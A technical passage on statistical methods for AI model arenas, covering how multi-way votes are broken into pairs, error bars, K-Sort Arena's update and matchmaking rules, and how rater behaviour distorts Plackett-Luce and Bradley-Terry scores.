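Breaking can fail for other forms of vote. Suppose the interface asks raters to click on their two favourites out of four, without ranking the two. A vote for A and B implies four pairs: A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. It seems natural to fit these with equal weight.

With the same weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, A is in the top two without D in 60.5 percent of votes, and D is in the top two without A in 12.3 percent. The implied pairs therefore give A odds of 4.9 to 1 against D, instead of the true 4 to 1. The fitted lead is about 276 Elo points instead of 241, and collecting more votes would narrow the error bar without correcting this bias.

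The error comes from dropping the votes that produce no pair between A and D. In some of those votes, both models made the top two, and A was ahead of D by odds of only 1.5 to 1. Leaving them out removes many of D's best results and makes A look stronger than it is.

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, build on earlier proofs to identify which pairs are safe to use. They call an output a separator if the vote places every other output above or below it. The safe pairs are those between a separator and the outputs below it, and all pairs from one separator must have the same weight. Any other pair can make the estimates wrong, however much data there is.

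In one example, a partial order of six items has 13 implied pairs, but only six of them are safe. In a best-mode vote, the winner is a separator, so all its pairs are safe. In a full ranking, every output except the last is a separator with something below it, so every implied pair is safe. A vote for two unordered favourites has no separator, so an analyst has to fit it with the Plackett-Luce likelihood by adding up the probabilities of all the orders consistent with the vote. This is easy with four outputs but slow with long lists.

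### What breaking costs in precision

Even when the pairs are safe, breaking a ranking into pairs loses some precision. Han and Xu's variance formulas show how much. The calculation is short for one model in one full ranking of four equal models.

The Plackett-Luce likelihood gives 0.479 units of information about the model's strength, a quarter of the ranking's total. For the broken pairs, the formula is

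information = (information the pairs would carry if independent)² / (variance of the number of opponents beaten)

The model takes part in three pairs. If these were independent, each would carry 0.25 units of information, for a total of 0.75. In a ranking, however, a model equal to its opponents is just as likely to beat 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them. The number it beats has a variance of 1.25, compared with 0.75 for three independent votes, because a lucky output beats all its opponents at once. The information is therefore 0.75²/1.25 = 0.45 units.

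Multiplying by four models and dividing by the 0.5 units in a pairwise vote gives 3.6 pairwise-equivalent votes for the broken ranking, compared with 3.83 for the full likelihood. Breaking the ranking wastes about 6 percent of the votes and makes the error bars about 3 percent wider.

Software that treats the six pairs as independent votes uses 0.75 units instead of 0.45, so its standard errors are too small by a factor of √(0.75/0.45), or about 1.3. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for other set sizes.

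| Outputs ranked (K) | Full likelihood: pairwise-equivalent votes | Broken pairs: pairwise-equivalent votes | Implied pairs | Error bars too narrow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 3 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 3.83 | 3.6 | 6 | 1.29 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 15 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 12.3 | 45 | 1.91 |

Breaking K-Sort Arena's 1,800 image rankings into pairwise comparisons would raise the correct 95 percent margin of error only slightly, from the 33 Elo points given earlier to about 34.

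For best-mode votes on four equal models, breaking loses no precision, but uncorrected error bars are too narrow by a factor of 1.41.

Han and Xu recommend breaking votes into pairs as a good alternative to the full likelihood, partly because it takes less computation. Their variance formula for full rankings goes through every possible order, 24 for four outputs and 40,320 for eight, while the formula for broken pairs uses only pairs and triples. At K = 4 the difference hardly matters, and the better reason to break votes is that an arena may already have working Bradley-Terry code.

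### Weights that recover the lost precision

Khetan and Oh recover part of the loss by giving the pairs different weights. Each pair's weight is 1 divided by the number of outputs ranked below the pair's winner. In a ranking of four, the top output's three pairs get a weight of 1/3 each, the runner-up's two pairs get 1/2 each, and the last pair gets 1. In their simulations of top-m rankings, with 1,024 items and 128 items per vote, this weighting was as accurate as fitting the full likelihood and more accurate than equal weights.

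With four outputs from equal models, their weights raise the value of a ranking broken into pairs from 3.6 to 3.72 pairwise votes. A small change to the weights recovers the full ranking's value of 3.83. When the rater picks one of j remaining outputs, each pair from that choice gets a weight of 2/j. The winner's three pairs then get 1/2 each, the runner-up's two remaining pairs get 2/3 each and the last pair gets 1, which adds up to 3.83.

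When the models are equally strong, this weighting also makes the error bars correct, because each vote now counts in proportion to the information it carries. This also holds for best mode, where three pairs weighted 1/2 each count as 1.5 pairwise votes. When the models are unequal, the strengths are still correct because all the pairs from one choice share a weight, but the error bars are only approximate.

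### Error bars computed by vote

When models differ in strength, or when the software doesn't accept weights, an analyst can correct the error bars by treating each whole vote as one data point.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the formula for broken rankings. Statisticians call this type of formula a sandwich estimator. In an arena, the calculation has three steps:

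1. Fit the strengths to the broken pairs as usual.
2. For each vote and each model in it, take the number of opponents the model beat and subtract the number the fitted strengths predict. Multiply these differences together for every two models in the vote, and for each model with itself, and add up the products over all votes.
3. Multiply the resulting matrix on both sides by the variance matrix that the Bradley-Terry software reports.

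In the second step, the analyst adds up the differences for all the pairs from one vote before squaring, so the result accounts for the correlation between them. Squaring each pair's difference separately would leave out that correlation and again make the margins too narrow.

Resampling whole votes, a form of the bootstrap, gives a similar answer with less mathematics. From an arena's 1,800 votes, the computer draws 1,800 at random with replacement, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all, and then refits the strengths. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the middle 95 percent of each model's scores as its error bar. All six pairs from a ranking must be drawn together, because drawing them one at a time would repeat the original mistake of treating them as independent.

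Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) follow the same principle in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*. They test whether two groups of people have different preferences by shuffling responses between the groups many times. When the responses are rankings, they keep each ranking whole, because the pairs within it are not necessarily independent.

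They also describe how to get independent pairs from a ranking by choosing pairs that share no output, without looking at the result. From a ranking of four, an analyst could keep A against B and C against D. Under Plackett-Luce these two pairs are independent, so ordinary software gives the right error bars. But they provide only as much information as two pairwise votes, so this method discards almost half of the ranking's information.

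Resampling has another advantage when an arena has few models. Two models that often appear in the same votes have correlated scores, so an analyst can't calculate the error bar on the gap between them from their separate error bars. Han and Xu's formula for a single model's variance assumes that any two models share only a small part of their votes. With resampling, the analyst can record the gap in every refit and measure its spread.

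Votes can also be correlated. If 20 raters cast all 1,800 votes, each rater's taste affects 90 votes on average. The analyst should then resample raters, keeping all of a rater's votes together.

### Ties and outputs left unranked

The records must distinguish between two outputs that a rater judged equal and two that the rater never compared. In best mode, a vote for A leaves B, C and D unranked relative to one another. Some rating software requires a rank for every output, so a programmer might enter the vote as 1, 2, 2, 2. If the software treats equal ranks as ties, it will record three ties that the rater never declared.

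Counting each false tie as half a win for both sides changes the scores a lot. In the 1,000 best-mode votes in which A, B, C and D won 400, 300, 200 and 100 times, it gives A 650 wins against D's 350, although the real record is 400 to 100. A's fitted lead over D falls from 241 Elo points to about 106. All the scores shrink towards the middle, and collecting more votes doesn't correct this. On a leaderboard that combines best mode and rank mode, only the best-mode votes would have this effect, so a model's score could depend on which mode its raters used.

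The table shows how to enter the main cases when breaking votes on four outputs.

| What the rater does | Pairs to enter | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A as the best | A over B, C and D | Any result between B, C and D |
| Puts A first and B second, then stops | A over B, C and D; B over C and D | A tie between C and D |
| Puts A first, B and C equal, D last | A over B, C and D; B and C over D; half a win each for B and C | Leaving out the tie without checking how this changes the scores |
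| Picks A and B as favourites, in no order | None; fit the vote with the full likelihood | Four pairs with equal weight |
| Rejects all four | A win for an extra item, "none", over all four | Ties between the four outputs |

The Plackett-Luce formula has no term for ties. A simple substitute is to count a tie as half a win for each side, but a gap between scores then predicts a model's share of the points, ties included, instead of its odds of winning. Leaving ties out could exaggerate the gaps, because raters probably declare ties when outputs are close. An arena should apply the same rule to every vote on its leaderboard.

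The extra item in the last row comes from Saha and Gaillard. When a customer buys nothing, they treat it as choosing a "no-choice" item with its own strength. In an arena, this item's score would show how good a model has to be before raters accept its output.

K-Sort Arena's best mode includes a tie option, which Li and colleagues say is for users who are unsure. A user who hesitated between A and B therefore gives the same vote as one who found all four pictures equally good. The vote doesn't identify which outputs tied, so an analyst can't safely convert it into pairwise comparisons.

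### K-Sort Arena's update rule

K-Sort Arena adjusts each model's mean μ and uncertainty σ after every vote instead of fitting all votes together. A further number β describes how much the quality of single outputs and the raters' judgements vary. When a model meets several opponents, its new variance is

new σ² = σ² × (1 − sum over opponents of (σ²/c²) × W)

where c² is the sum of σ² and β² for the model and the opponent. W lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the result is more surprising. For two models with equal means it is 0.64. The mean moves by a similar sum, going up for each opponent the model beats and down for each opponent it loses to.

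Li and colleagues derive this rule from Bayes' theorem for two models, and their supplement gives the steps only for that case. The sum for K models treats each opponent as a separate vote, which distorts both the uncertainty and the scores.

The size of the problem depends on the starting values. TrueSkill, the rating system for online games that partly inspired K-Sort Arena, commonly starts every player with μ = 25, σ = 25/3 and β = 25/6. With these values, each comparison with an equally rated opponent removes 25.5 percent of the starting variance. The next table compares the rule with the exact Bayesian result for a full ranking under the same assumptions, averaged over all places.

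| Outputs ranked (K) | Variance removed by the rule | Variance removed by the exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 46% |
| 5 | 102% | 51% |
| 6 | 127% | 55% |

For five or more outputs, the rule gives an impossible negative variance. With these starting values, the exact calculation can never remove more than 80 percent of the variance, because a vote depends on how good one output from each model was, and even knowing that perfectly would leave some doubt about a model's average quality.

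At K = 4, the variance stays positive when all the models are new, but the rule's updates are still too large. A new model that wins its first vote should move from a mean of 25 to 32.7, but the rule moves it to 37.6. Its leaderboard score, the mean minus three times the uncertainty, should rise from 0 to 13.4 but rises to 25.5.

Four outputs are also too many when a new model meets established ones. Suppose its three opponents have the same mean and an uncertainty of 1 each. Because c² is now smaller, each opponent removes 42 percent of the new model's variance, so the three together remove 126 percent. Such votes should be common on K-Sort Arena, whose matchmaking gives new models frequent votes early on so that they catch up with the others.

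The rule therefore needs a floor that keeps the variance above zero, but the published formula doesn't include one. Anyone who reuses the platform's open-source code should check whether it has a floor and how high it is. A very low floor prevents a crash but still lets a model's variance drop almost to zero. The model then keeps nearly the same score whatever happens in later votes, because each change in its mean is proportional to its variance.

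How the code handles best-mode votes also needs checking. The published sums include only opponents ranked strictly above or below the model. If the code gives the three losers equal ranks and follows these sums, it correctly records no result between them. If it passes the ranks to a general rating library, it may record the losers as tied. The published sums also ignore ties that a rater declared, so a vote that ties all four outputs changes nothing.

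A simple fix for full rankings is to multiply every term by 3/(K+1), or 0.6 for four outputs. With the starting values above, the rule then removes 46 percent of the variance, matching the exact average, and moves the winner's mean to 32.6 instead of 32.7. For a published leaderboard, it is better to store the votes and refit them all with the Plackett-Luce likelihood. Refitting a few thousand votes on a few dozen models takes little computing time, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which the votes arrived.

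### Listwise and pairwise fitting in reward models

Developers of language models face the same choice when they train a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score a language model's answers. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Its labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into every possible pair of answers, for up to 36 pairs.

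When OpenAI shuffled these pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass: it learned the peculiarities of its training examples and did worse on new ones. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the network trained on it eight times in that pass. OpenAI solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training item, which also saved computing time because the network scored each answer only once. The loss function was still the broken likelihood, so the change did not recover the precision lost by breaking.

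Zhu and colleagues compared the full Plackett-Luce likelihood with InstructGPT's method, which breaks each ranking into pairs. Their theoretical analysis assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer. Both methods converge on the true reward, and the full likelihood has smaller variance when there is plenty of data. For limited data, the guarantees are better for InstructGPT's method, because the error bound for the full likelihood grows with K and the bound for pairs does not. They attribute this to a loose proof rather than a real weakness of the full likelihood.

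In 2026, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs compared the two methods on the same kind of rankings in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing its task. The researchers trained one reward model with the Plackett-Luce likelihood and another on rankings broken into pairs. They then trained the robot on each reward and measured how often it succeeded. They used three tasks and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

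Broken pairs had a higher average success rate than Plackett-Luce in six of the nine comparisons and a lower one in three. The largest difference was on the button-pressing task with rankings of five, where Plackett-Luce reached 26 percent and broken pairs 7 percent. That difference had a p-value of 0.045 before correction for the number of comparisons and 0.405 after, so none of the differences was statistically significant.

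This experiment couldn't have detected an advantage as small as the theory predicts. For rankings of three to five equally strong items, breaking them into pairs loses 4 to 8 percent of the information, while the standard errors on the success rates ranged from about 3 to 22 percentage points. The rankings also came from an AI model, and robot success is an indirect measure of how well a method estimates strengths. The result suggests that the choice of likelihood matters less in practice than other sources of variation, which is consistent with the small loss in Han and Xu's formulas.

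## What K-Sort Arena's simulations show about speed

In simulations, K-Sort Arena needed 716 votes to put 50 models in the right order, while an Elo system with random pairs needed 11,692. The claimed 16.3-fold speed-up is the ratio of these numbers, so it compares two complete systems. Showing raters four outputs instead of two accounts for a factor of about two. The rest comes from the scoring method and the choice of opponents, which a pairwise arena could also improve.

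### How the simulation works

Li and colleagues gave each of the 50 simulated models a hidden rank, which decided the result of each vote. In one test, each result also had a 5 percent chance of contradicting the ranks. The scoring method used only the results to update the leaderboard as votes came in. To measure the leaderboard's error, they squared the difference between each model's position and its hidden rank, then averaged over all the models. A system had converged once this error reached zero and stayed there.

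This is a strict standard. If 48 models are in the right place and two neighbours are swapped, the error is 2/50, or 0.04, and the system has not converged. Arenas with real voters are less strict, since they let models with overlapping error bars share a rank.

### Three changes at once

The main comparison changes the number of outputs, the scoring method and the matchmaking all at once. The Elo baseline keeps a single number for each model and picks pairs at random. K-Sort Arena uses the bell-curve scores described earlier and a matchmaking rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which balances promising match-ups against rarely tried ones. The other tests change fewer things at a time.

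| Outputs per vote | Scoring | Matchmaking | Votes until the order is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Elo | Random | 11,692 |
| 2 | Bell curve | UCB | About 1,500 |
| 4 | Bell curve | Random | Not reached after 3,000 |
| 4 | Bell curve | UCB | 716 |

The number of votes falls by a factor of 7.8 from the first row to the second, with the rater still looking at two outputs. Showing four outputs instead of two reduces it by a further factor of 2.1, for a combined factor of 16.3.

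The two-output test probably compares matchmaking as well as scoring methods, although Li and colleagues present it as a comparison of scoring methods alone. With random matchmaking, their scoring method had still not settled after 3,000 votes on four outputs. In the two-output test it settled after 1,500 votes, which is very unlikely unless UCB was choosing the pairs. If the Elo run kept its random pairs, the factor of 7.8 combines the effects of scoring and matchmaking.

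In these tests, matchmaking affects speed more than the form of the vote does. With four outputs per vote and the same scoring, random matchmaking needs at least four times as many votes as UCB matchmaking. Pairwise voting with UCB needs at most half as many votes as four-way voting with random matchmaking.

### From two outputs to four

K-Sort Arena's conversion counts each of the six pairs in a ranking of four as a full pairwise vote, so 250 rankings would replace 1,500 pairwise votes. At the Fisher value of 3.83 pairwise votes per ranking, it would take about 390 rankings, but in the simulation it took 716.

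The Fisher value assumes noisy votes on random sets of equal models, so it may not hold here. Matchmaking probably explains part of the shortfall. The platform chooses each pair directly when voters compare two outputs, but when they compare four, it chooses one model and three opponents for it. The vote then also compares those opponents with each other, whether or not these three comparisons are useful.

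The gain disappears if we count clicks. At four clicks each, 716 rankings take 2,864 clicks, while the pairwise votes take about 1,500. Even if the interface filled in the last place automatically, the rankings would take 2,148 clicks.

The rankings use 2,864 images and the pairs about 3,000, so an arena that pays for each generated image would save almost no money by using rankings. It would save rater time only if ranking four images took less than 2.1 times as long as choosing between two, and the simulation doesn't measure how long either task takes.

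Li and colleagues also tried ranking six outputs per vote. The error fell faster at first than with four, but small fluctuations delayed reaching the exact order, so they chose four as a compromise. If every pair in a ranking added the same amount of information, a ranking of six, with 15 pairs, should be worth 2.5 rankings of four, with 6 pairs each. The fluctuations may come from the scoring rather than the votes, because the published update rule overcorrects more as K grows.

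### Votes with almost no noise

If votes were error-free, ranking models would be a sorting problem. Binary insertion, a textbook sorting method, takes the models one at a time and finds each one's place by repeatedly halving the list. It sorts 50 models with at most 237 pairwise comparisons, far fewer than any system in the table. Arenas can't use it because one wrong vote can send a model to the wrong half of the list.

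The 5 percent test makes voting only slightly harder, raising the number of votes K-Sort Arena's scoring needed with two outputs from 1,500 to about 2,000. With a 5 percent error rate, even neighbours on the leaderboard get the expected result 95 times in 100, as if they were 510 Elo points apart. The two leading image models on Artificial Analysis were 6 points apart in autumn 2026. It would take about 13,400 direct votes between those two models to make that gap twice its standard error, more than the Elo baseline needed to order all 50 simulated models.

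Votes on real models often go against the stronger one. In a check of vote quality by Chiang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena users gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81 percent against Llama-2-13b and 76 percent against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Even two experts who fact-checked the same answers agreed in only 79 to 90 percent of cases.

K-Sort Arena's voters are inconsistent too, despite their training. To build the dataset for *K-Sort Eval*, Li and colleagues kept only votes whose order had a correlation above 0.75 with the leaderboard, and they describe the rest as contaminated. Some of those excluded votes may reflect a weak model producing a good picture, and a realistic simulation needs that kind of variation.

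Li and colleagues report no separate simulation of best mode in the paper or its supplement, so only the additive-pairs assumption supports the mode's claimed efficiency.

With four outputs per vote, best mode could not pass this convergence test even if every vote were error-free. The three weakest of the 50 models would lose every vote they appeared in, because any set of four includes at least one better model. No number of votes would be enough to rank those three against each other, whereas pairwise votes and full rankings can order them.

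### Why the Elo baseline is slow

Elo updates ratings after each vote. The winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, in proportion to how surprising the result was. With a step size of 32 points, a common choice in chess, a win between two equally rated players moves each rating by 16 points. The thousandth vote can move a rating as far as the first, so two close models can keep swapping places.

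A fitted Bradley-Terry model uses all the votes together, so each new vote moves the scores less as votes accumulate. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti show in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* that fixed-step Elo ratings keep varying around slightly biased values. Smaller steps reduce both the variation and the bias but make the ratings adjust more slowly. They also prove that averaging each rating over time, after an initial period, brings it close to the true strength about as quickly as good fitting methods do. Much of Elo's instability therefore comes from using the latest rating instead of an average.

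This makes exact convergence an unsuitable test for Elo. Elo could settle in the simulation because error-free results let the ratings spread out until few votes differed much from the predicted results. With realistic noise and close models, Elo might never keep the models in the exact order, and the claimed speed-up could then be arbitrarily large.

Chatbot Arena had already stopped using Elo when Li and colleagues cited Elo's oscillation as evidence that the platform was unreliable. Chiang and colleagues announced the change to a fitted Bradley-Terry model in December 2023, eight months before *K-Sort Arena* appeared. Before the change, they had steadied the Elo scores by averaging over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. Chatbot Arena also did not pick its pairs uniformly at random.

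*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the one-at-a-time update with a maximum-likelihood fit to make arena rankings stable. A fitted baseline is now easy to run because *Arena-Rank*, the package LMArena uses for its leaderboards, is open source.

Li and colleagues did not test a fitted baseline, but a calculation gives an idea of the result. When votes contain no errors, every other model either beats both of two neighbours or loses to both, so only a direct vote can put the neighbours in order. Fifty models have 49 neighbouring pairs among 1,225 possible pairs. With random pairing, all 49 will have met after about 5,500 votes on average. At that point, a Bradley-Terry fit with a very weak prior would give the exact order. (It needs the prior because error-free results would otherwise push the strengths to infinity.)

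Against this baseline, K-Sort Arena's advantage would be about 7.7-fold instead of 16.3-fold, and that would still include the benefit of UCB over random pairing. The 5,500 votes is an average, with a standard deviation of about 1,600 votes between runs, so a ratio based on single runs would be less precise than the three digits in 16.3 suggest.

### K-Sort Arena's matchmaking

The platform builds each vote around one model, called the pivot. It chooses the model with the fewest comparisons so far, then adds the K−1 opponents with the highest values of

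U = |S(pivot) − S(opponent)| + α × √(ln n / m)

Here S is a model's leaderboard score, n is the number of comparisons so far, m is the number of times these two models have met, and α is usually 1. The second term favours opponents that the pivot has rarely met.

Li and colleagues write that the rule favours opponents of similar skill, but the first term has a plus sign, which rewards a large gap. Suppose the pivot has a score of 25 after 1,000 comparisons and has met two opponents, with scores of 24 and 15, four times each. The second term is 1.3 for both, so the formula gives the closer opponent 2.3 and the more distant one 11.3, and the platform picks the more distant one. With a minus sign, it would pick the closer one.

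The plus sign is probably a misprint. In *K-Sort Eval*, Li and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the score gap in the matching rule. They explain that the result is most uncertain when models are similar in strength, because each wins about half the time. The platform's matchmaking code is public, in matchmaker.py, and anyone who reuses the rule should check the sign there rather than copy the printed formula.

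The sign may have little effect on the two-output simulation. When two models have never been compared, m is zero and the second term is infinite, so the formula, taken literally, puts new pairs ahead of all others. With K = 2, the platform would then go through all 1,225 pairs before repeating one. If the votes contain no errors, counting each model's wins across all those pairs gives the exact order. K-Sort Arena's two-output run converged after about 1,500 votes, soon after the platform would have covered every pair.

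The supplement's proof that UCB beats random selection applies to a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed average payouts. The gambler does best by finding the best machine and playing it almost every time, but in an arena, repeating a match-up becomes less useful as its result becomes clear. The proof therefore doesn't show that UCB ranks models faster.

With noisy votes and a fitted model, careful matchmaking seems to save much less. Chiang and colleagues simulated votes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to 213,576 real votes. Random pairing needed 17,200 votes to estimate the scores to a set precision, 5 percent more than the 16,400 their adaptive rule needed. To estimate every pair's win rate, random pairing needed 54 percent more votes than the adaptive rule. Neither target is the same as recovering an exact order, but 5 percent is far smaller than the fourfold difference in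 K-Sort Arena's simulation.

### Placing a new model

The most useful result for a working arena comes from adding one model to an existing ranking of 50. Li and colleagues started the new model in 51st place and gave it a true rank of 31. K-Sort Arena moved it to that rank after only about 30 comparisons.

The pivot rule helps here because it puts the newcomer, which has the fewest comparisons, in every early vote. If the platform drew four of the 51 models at random, the newcomer would appear in 8 percent of votes and would need about 380 votes to appear 30 times. A pairwise arena can give newcomers the same priority, but each vote compares the newcomer with one opponent, while a ranking of four compares it with three.

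With real voters, the new model's place would be less certain. If each vote compared it with three equally strong models whose ratings were already well established, 30 full rankings would give a 95 percent margin of about 90 Elo points either way. Thirty pairwise votes against such models would give about 124 points. Either margin could be enough to show that a model belongs near the top or the bottom, but a margin of 9 points, like those on Artificial Analysis' image leaderboard, would take about 3,000 full rankings.

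*K-Sort Eval* reports a test that used real images but an AI model's votes. Li and colleagues treated FLUX.1-dev, an image model already on the leaderboard, as a newcomer and had GPT-4o rank its output with four others each time. FLUX.1-dev returned to fifth place, its existing position, after 81 rankings. The simulation took only 30, but it used a different stopping rule, whereas *K-Sort Eval* stops when the score's uncertainty falls below a threshold. The result also isn't independent of the leaderboard, because Li and colleagues had filtered the comparison sets to agree with it.

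### A simulation that would isolate the vote form

A fair comparison of vote forms would hold the fitting method and the matchmaking constant and use realistic noise. An evaluator could run it as follows:

1. Give 50 models strengths with gaps like those on a real leaderboard.
2. For each output on the screen, add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to its model's strength in logits, and sort the outputs by the result. This produces rankings that follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly.
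3. Record the winner of two outputs for a pairwise vote, the first of four for best mode, and the whole order of four for rank mode.
4. Fit all three kinds of vote with the Plackett-Luce likelihood.
5. Run every vote form with random matchmaking, then again with the same adaptive rule, and repeat everything with many random seeds.

*Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) provides a suitable design for the best-mode runs, with fixed scores, randomly chosen sets of items and only the top choice recorded. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) provides evidence for fitting whole votes. It reports that models of whole comparisons predicted unseen results better than models of the implied pairs, except in election data, where the two did about equally well.

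The evaluator should measure the error in the estimated strengths rather than wait for a perfect ranking. The Fisher values predict the simulation's results when 50 equally strong models are matched at random. The table gives the effort needed to reach a standard error of 17 Elo points on the gap between any two models.

| Vote form | Votes | Outputs shown | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 19,600 | 39,200 | 19,600 |
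| Best of four | 13,100 | 52,300 | 13,100 |
| Full ranking of four | 5,100 | 20,500 | 20,500 |

Best mode needs the fewest clicks but the most images, and full rankings need about half as many images as pairwise votes. The simulation would show how much unequal strengths and adaptive matchmaking change these ratios. Multiplying each number of votes by a measured time per vote would then give the total rater hours.

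A last set of runs should generate votes that don't follow the Plackett-Luce model. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) found that most of the real match data they studied departed significantly from the Bradley-Terry model, even though those matches had only two sides.

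## When raters' choices break the model

A best-of-four vote is worth 1.5 pairwise votes, and a full ranking 3.83, only if raters follow the Plackett-Luce model. Real raters often don't. Near-identical outputs, differences of taste and Gaussian noise bias scores from best-only votes, but the pairs in a full ranking still agree with direct pairwise votes. Full rankings are distorted when raters order the lower places carelessly, or when the other outputs shown change how they compare two outputs. An evaluator can find out which of these problems an arena has by collecting direct pairwise votes on some of the same outputs.

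### Near-copies split the best-mode vote

Suppose half the raters prefer model A's photographic look and half prefer model B's painted look, so pairwise votes between the two models split evenly. The arena then adds B′, a new version of B whose pictures look almost the same as B's. Pairwise votes split evenly for all three pairs.

In a best-mode vote on the three outputs, the 50 percent of raters who like the photographic look all choose A, and the rest split evenly between B and B′, with 25 percent each. A Plackett-Luce fit then puts A ahead of B by ln(50/25) = 0.69 logits, or 120 Elo points, although A and B would tie in a direct vote.

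Full rankings keep the correct result. The possible orders are A > B > B′, A > B′ > B, B > B′ > A, and B′ > B > A, each with 25 percent of the votes. A is above B in the first two, so A still wins half of the A-B pairs. Splitting these rankings into equally weighted pairs gives all three models the same score.

The full Plackett-Luce likelihood does worse on the same rankings, putting A 43 Elo points below B. Raters who pick B first always pick B′ over A next, and the likelihood counts this as further evidence against A. The 2/j weights that recover the precision lost by breaking cause a similar error of 39 points because they give later choices more weight.

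Equal-weight breaking loses the equivalent of about 6 percent of the votes when Plackett-Luce holds, but it needs a much weaker assumption. It works if raters put A above B in a ranking as often as they would prefer A in a direct vote. This is true whenever they judge each output on its own merits, whatever the pattern of their tastes. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) studies this wider class of models and gives a general condition under which using every pair is the only form of breaking that finds the right strengths.

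In a large arena, the bias in best-mode scores depends on how often the two copies, B and B′, appear together. With 35 equally good models and random sets of four, B′ appears in only 6 percent of the votes that include both A and B. B's score falls by about 7 Elo points, roughly the gap between the two leading image models on Artificial Analysis. Matchmaking that favours opponents of similar strength would show B and B′ together more often and increase the bias. The simplest remedy in best mode is never to show two versions of the same model on one screen.

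AI voters can have the same problem. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI decision model, on tasks such as labeling bank customers' questions. Adding a clone of an existing option typically shifted the log-odds between the right label and its main rival by 0.43 to 0.52 logits, or 75 to 90 Elo points. The clone changed Jev's top choice on 15 percent of the bank questions, compared with 5 to 6 percent for other added options.

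### Raters who differ in taste

Best mode also favours models that divide opinion. Suppose half of all raters put model P first among four and the other half put it last, while the other three models are equally good. A fit to pairs from full rankings rates all four models equally, because P wins half of its pairwise votes against each of the others. In best mode, P gets 50 percent of the votes and each of the others gets about 17 percent, so the fit puts P ahead by ln(3) = 1.10 logits, or 191 Elo points.

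Differences between prompts can have the same effect. A model that draws the best portraits and the worst street signs will win votes on portraits and lose them on street signs, even if all raters agree.

Whether P should lead depends on what the leaderboard is for. Someone who generates one picture with each of four models and keeps the best may want to know how often each model's picture is kept, and best mode measures that directly. The score misleads only readers who take it as a prediction of pairwise wins.

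When no set of strengths can reproduce the win rates, the fitted scores also depend on how often each pair of models is compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley-Terry fit then gives the closest available approximation, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. Two arenas with the same models and the same population of raters could therefore publish different scores if they paired the models differently, however many votes they collected.

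Even pairwise votes can hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer A by 2 logits and 40 percent prefer B by 4 logits. A wins 88 percent of the votes in the first group and 2 percent in the second, or 54 percent overall. But the average preference across all users is 0.4 logits in favour of B.

An earlier proof showed that one comparison per user may never identify the model with the highest average utility, even with unlimited users. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proposes asking the same user to compare the same two models on the same task several times. In the worst case, the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between two models. One of the paper's methods needs only a constant number of repeats on average.

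Open arenas rarely get such repeats. Aiyer and Shao point out that Chatbot Arena's early data had fewer than three votes per user. A K-wise ranking doesn't provide them either, because it includes each pair only once.

For most evaluators, publishing separate scores for different groups of raters or kinds of prompt is a more practical remedy. The shuffling test by Rastogi and colleagues can show whether two groups really differ.

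### Gaussian noise

Rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly when the random variation in each output's appeal has a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail. K-Sort Arena assumes a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. Saha and Gopalan note that this leads to a different choice model, the multinomial probit, which has no simple formula for the chance that an output wins. The probit model also violates IIA, so the pairs implied by a best-mode vote don't have the same odds as direct pairwise votes.

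Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, work through a case with three options, A, B and C, whose average utilities are 2.22, 1.11 and 0. The noise is Gaussian, with the same variance as the Gumbel noise in the Plackett-Luce model. In a vote on all three, A wins 68.6 percent of the time, B 24.7 percent and C 6.7 percent.

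In a direct vote, B beats C 73 percent of the time. B wins 24.7/(24.7 + 6.7), or 79 percent, of the best-mode votes that go to either B or C. The table converts the results for all three pairs into Elo points. The last two columns show what an analyst would get from unlimited full rankings.

| Gap | Direct votes | Best mode | Full rankings, Plackett-Luce likelihood | Full rankings, equal-weight pairs |
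|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 173 | 177 | 178 | 177 |
| B over C | 173 | 227 | 165 | 177 |
| A over C | 363 | 404 | 343 | 354 |

Best mode gets the gap between the two strongest options almost right but makes the gap between the two weakest 54 points too wide. To win, C has to beat both A and B, which takes a very lucky draw. Such draws are rarer under a Gaussian distribution than under a Gumbel one, and C's wins depend on them more than B's do. Fitting full rankings works better with either method, and equal-weight pairs come within 9 points on every gap. The remaining error for equal-weight pairs comes from the slight mismatch between the logistic and Gaussian curves.

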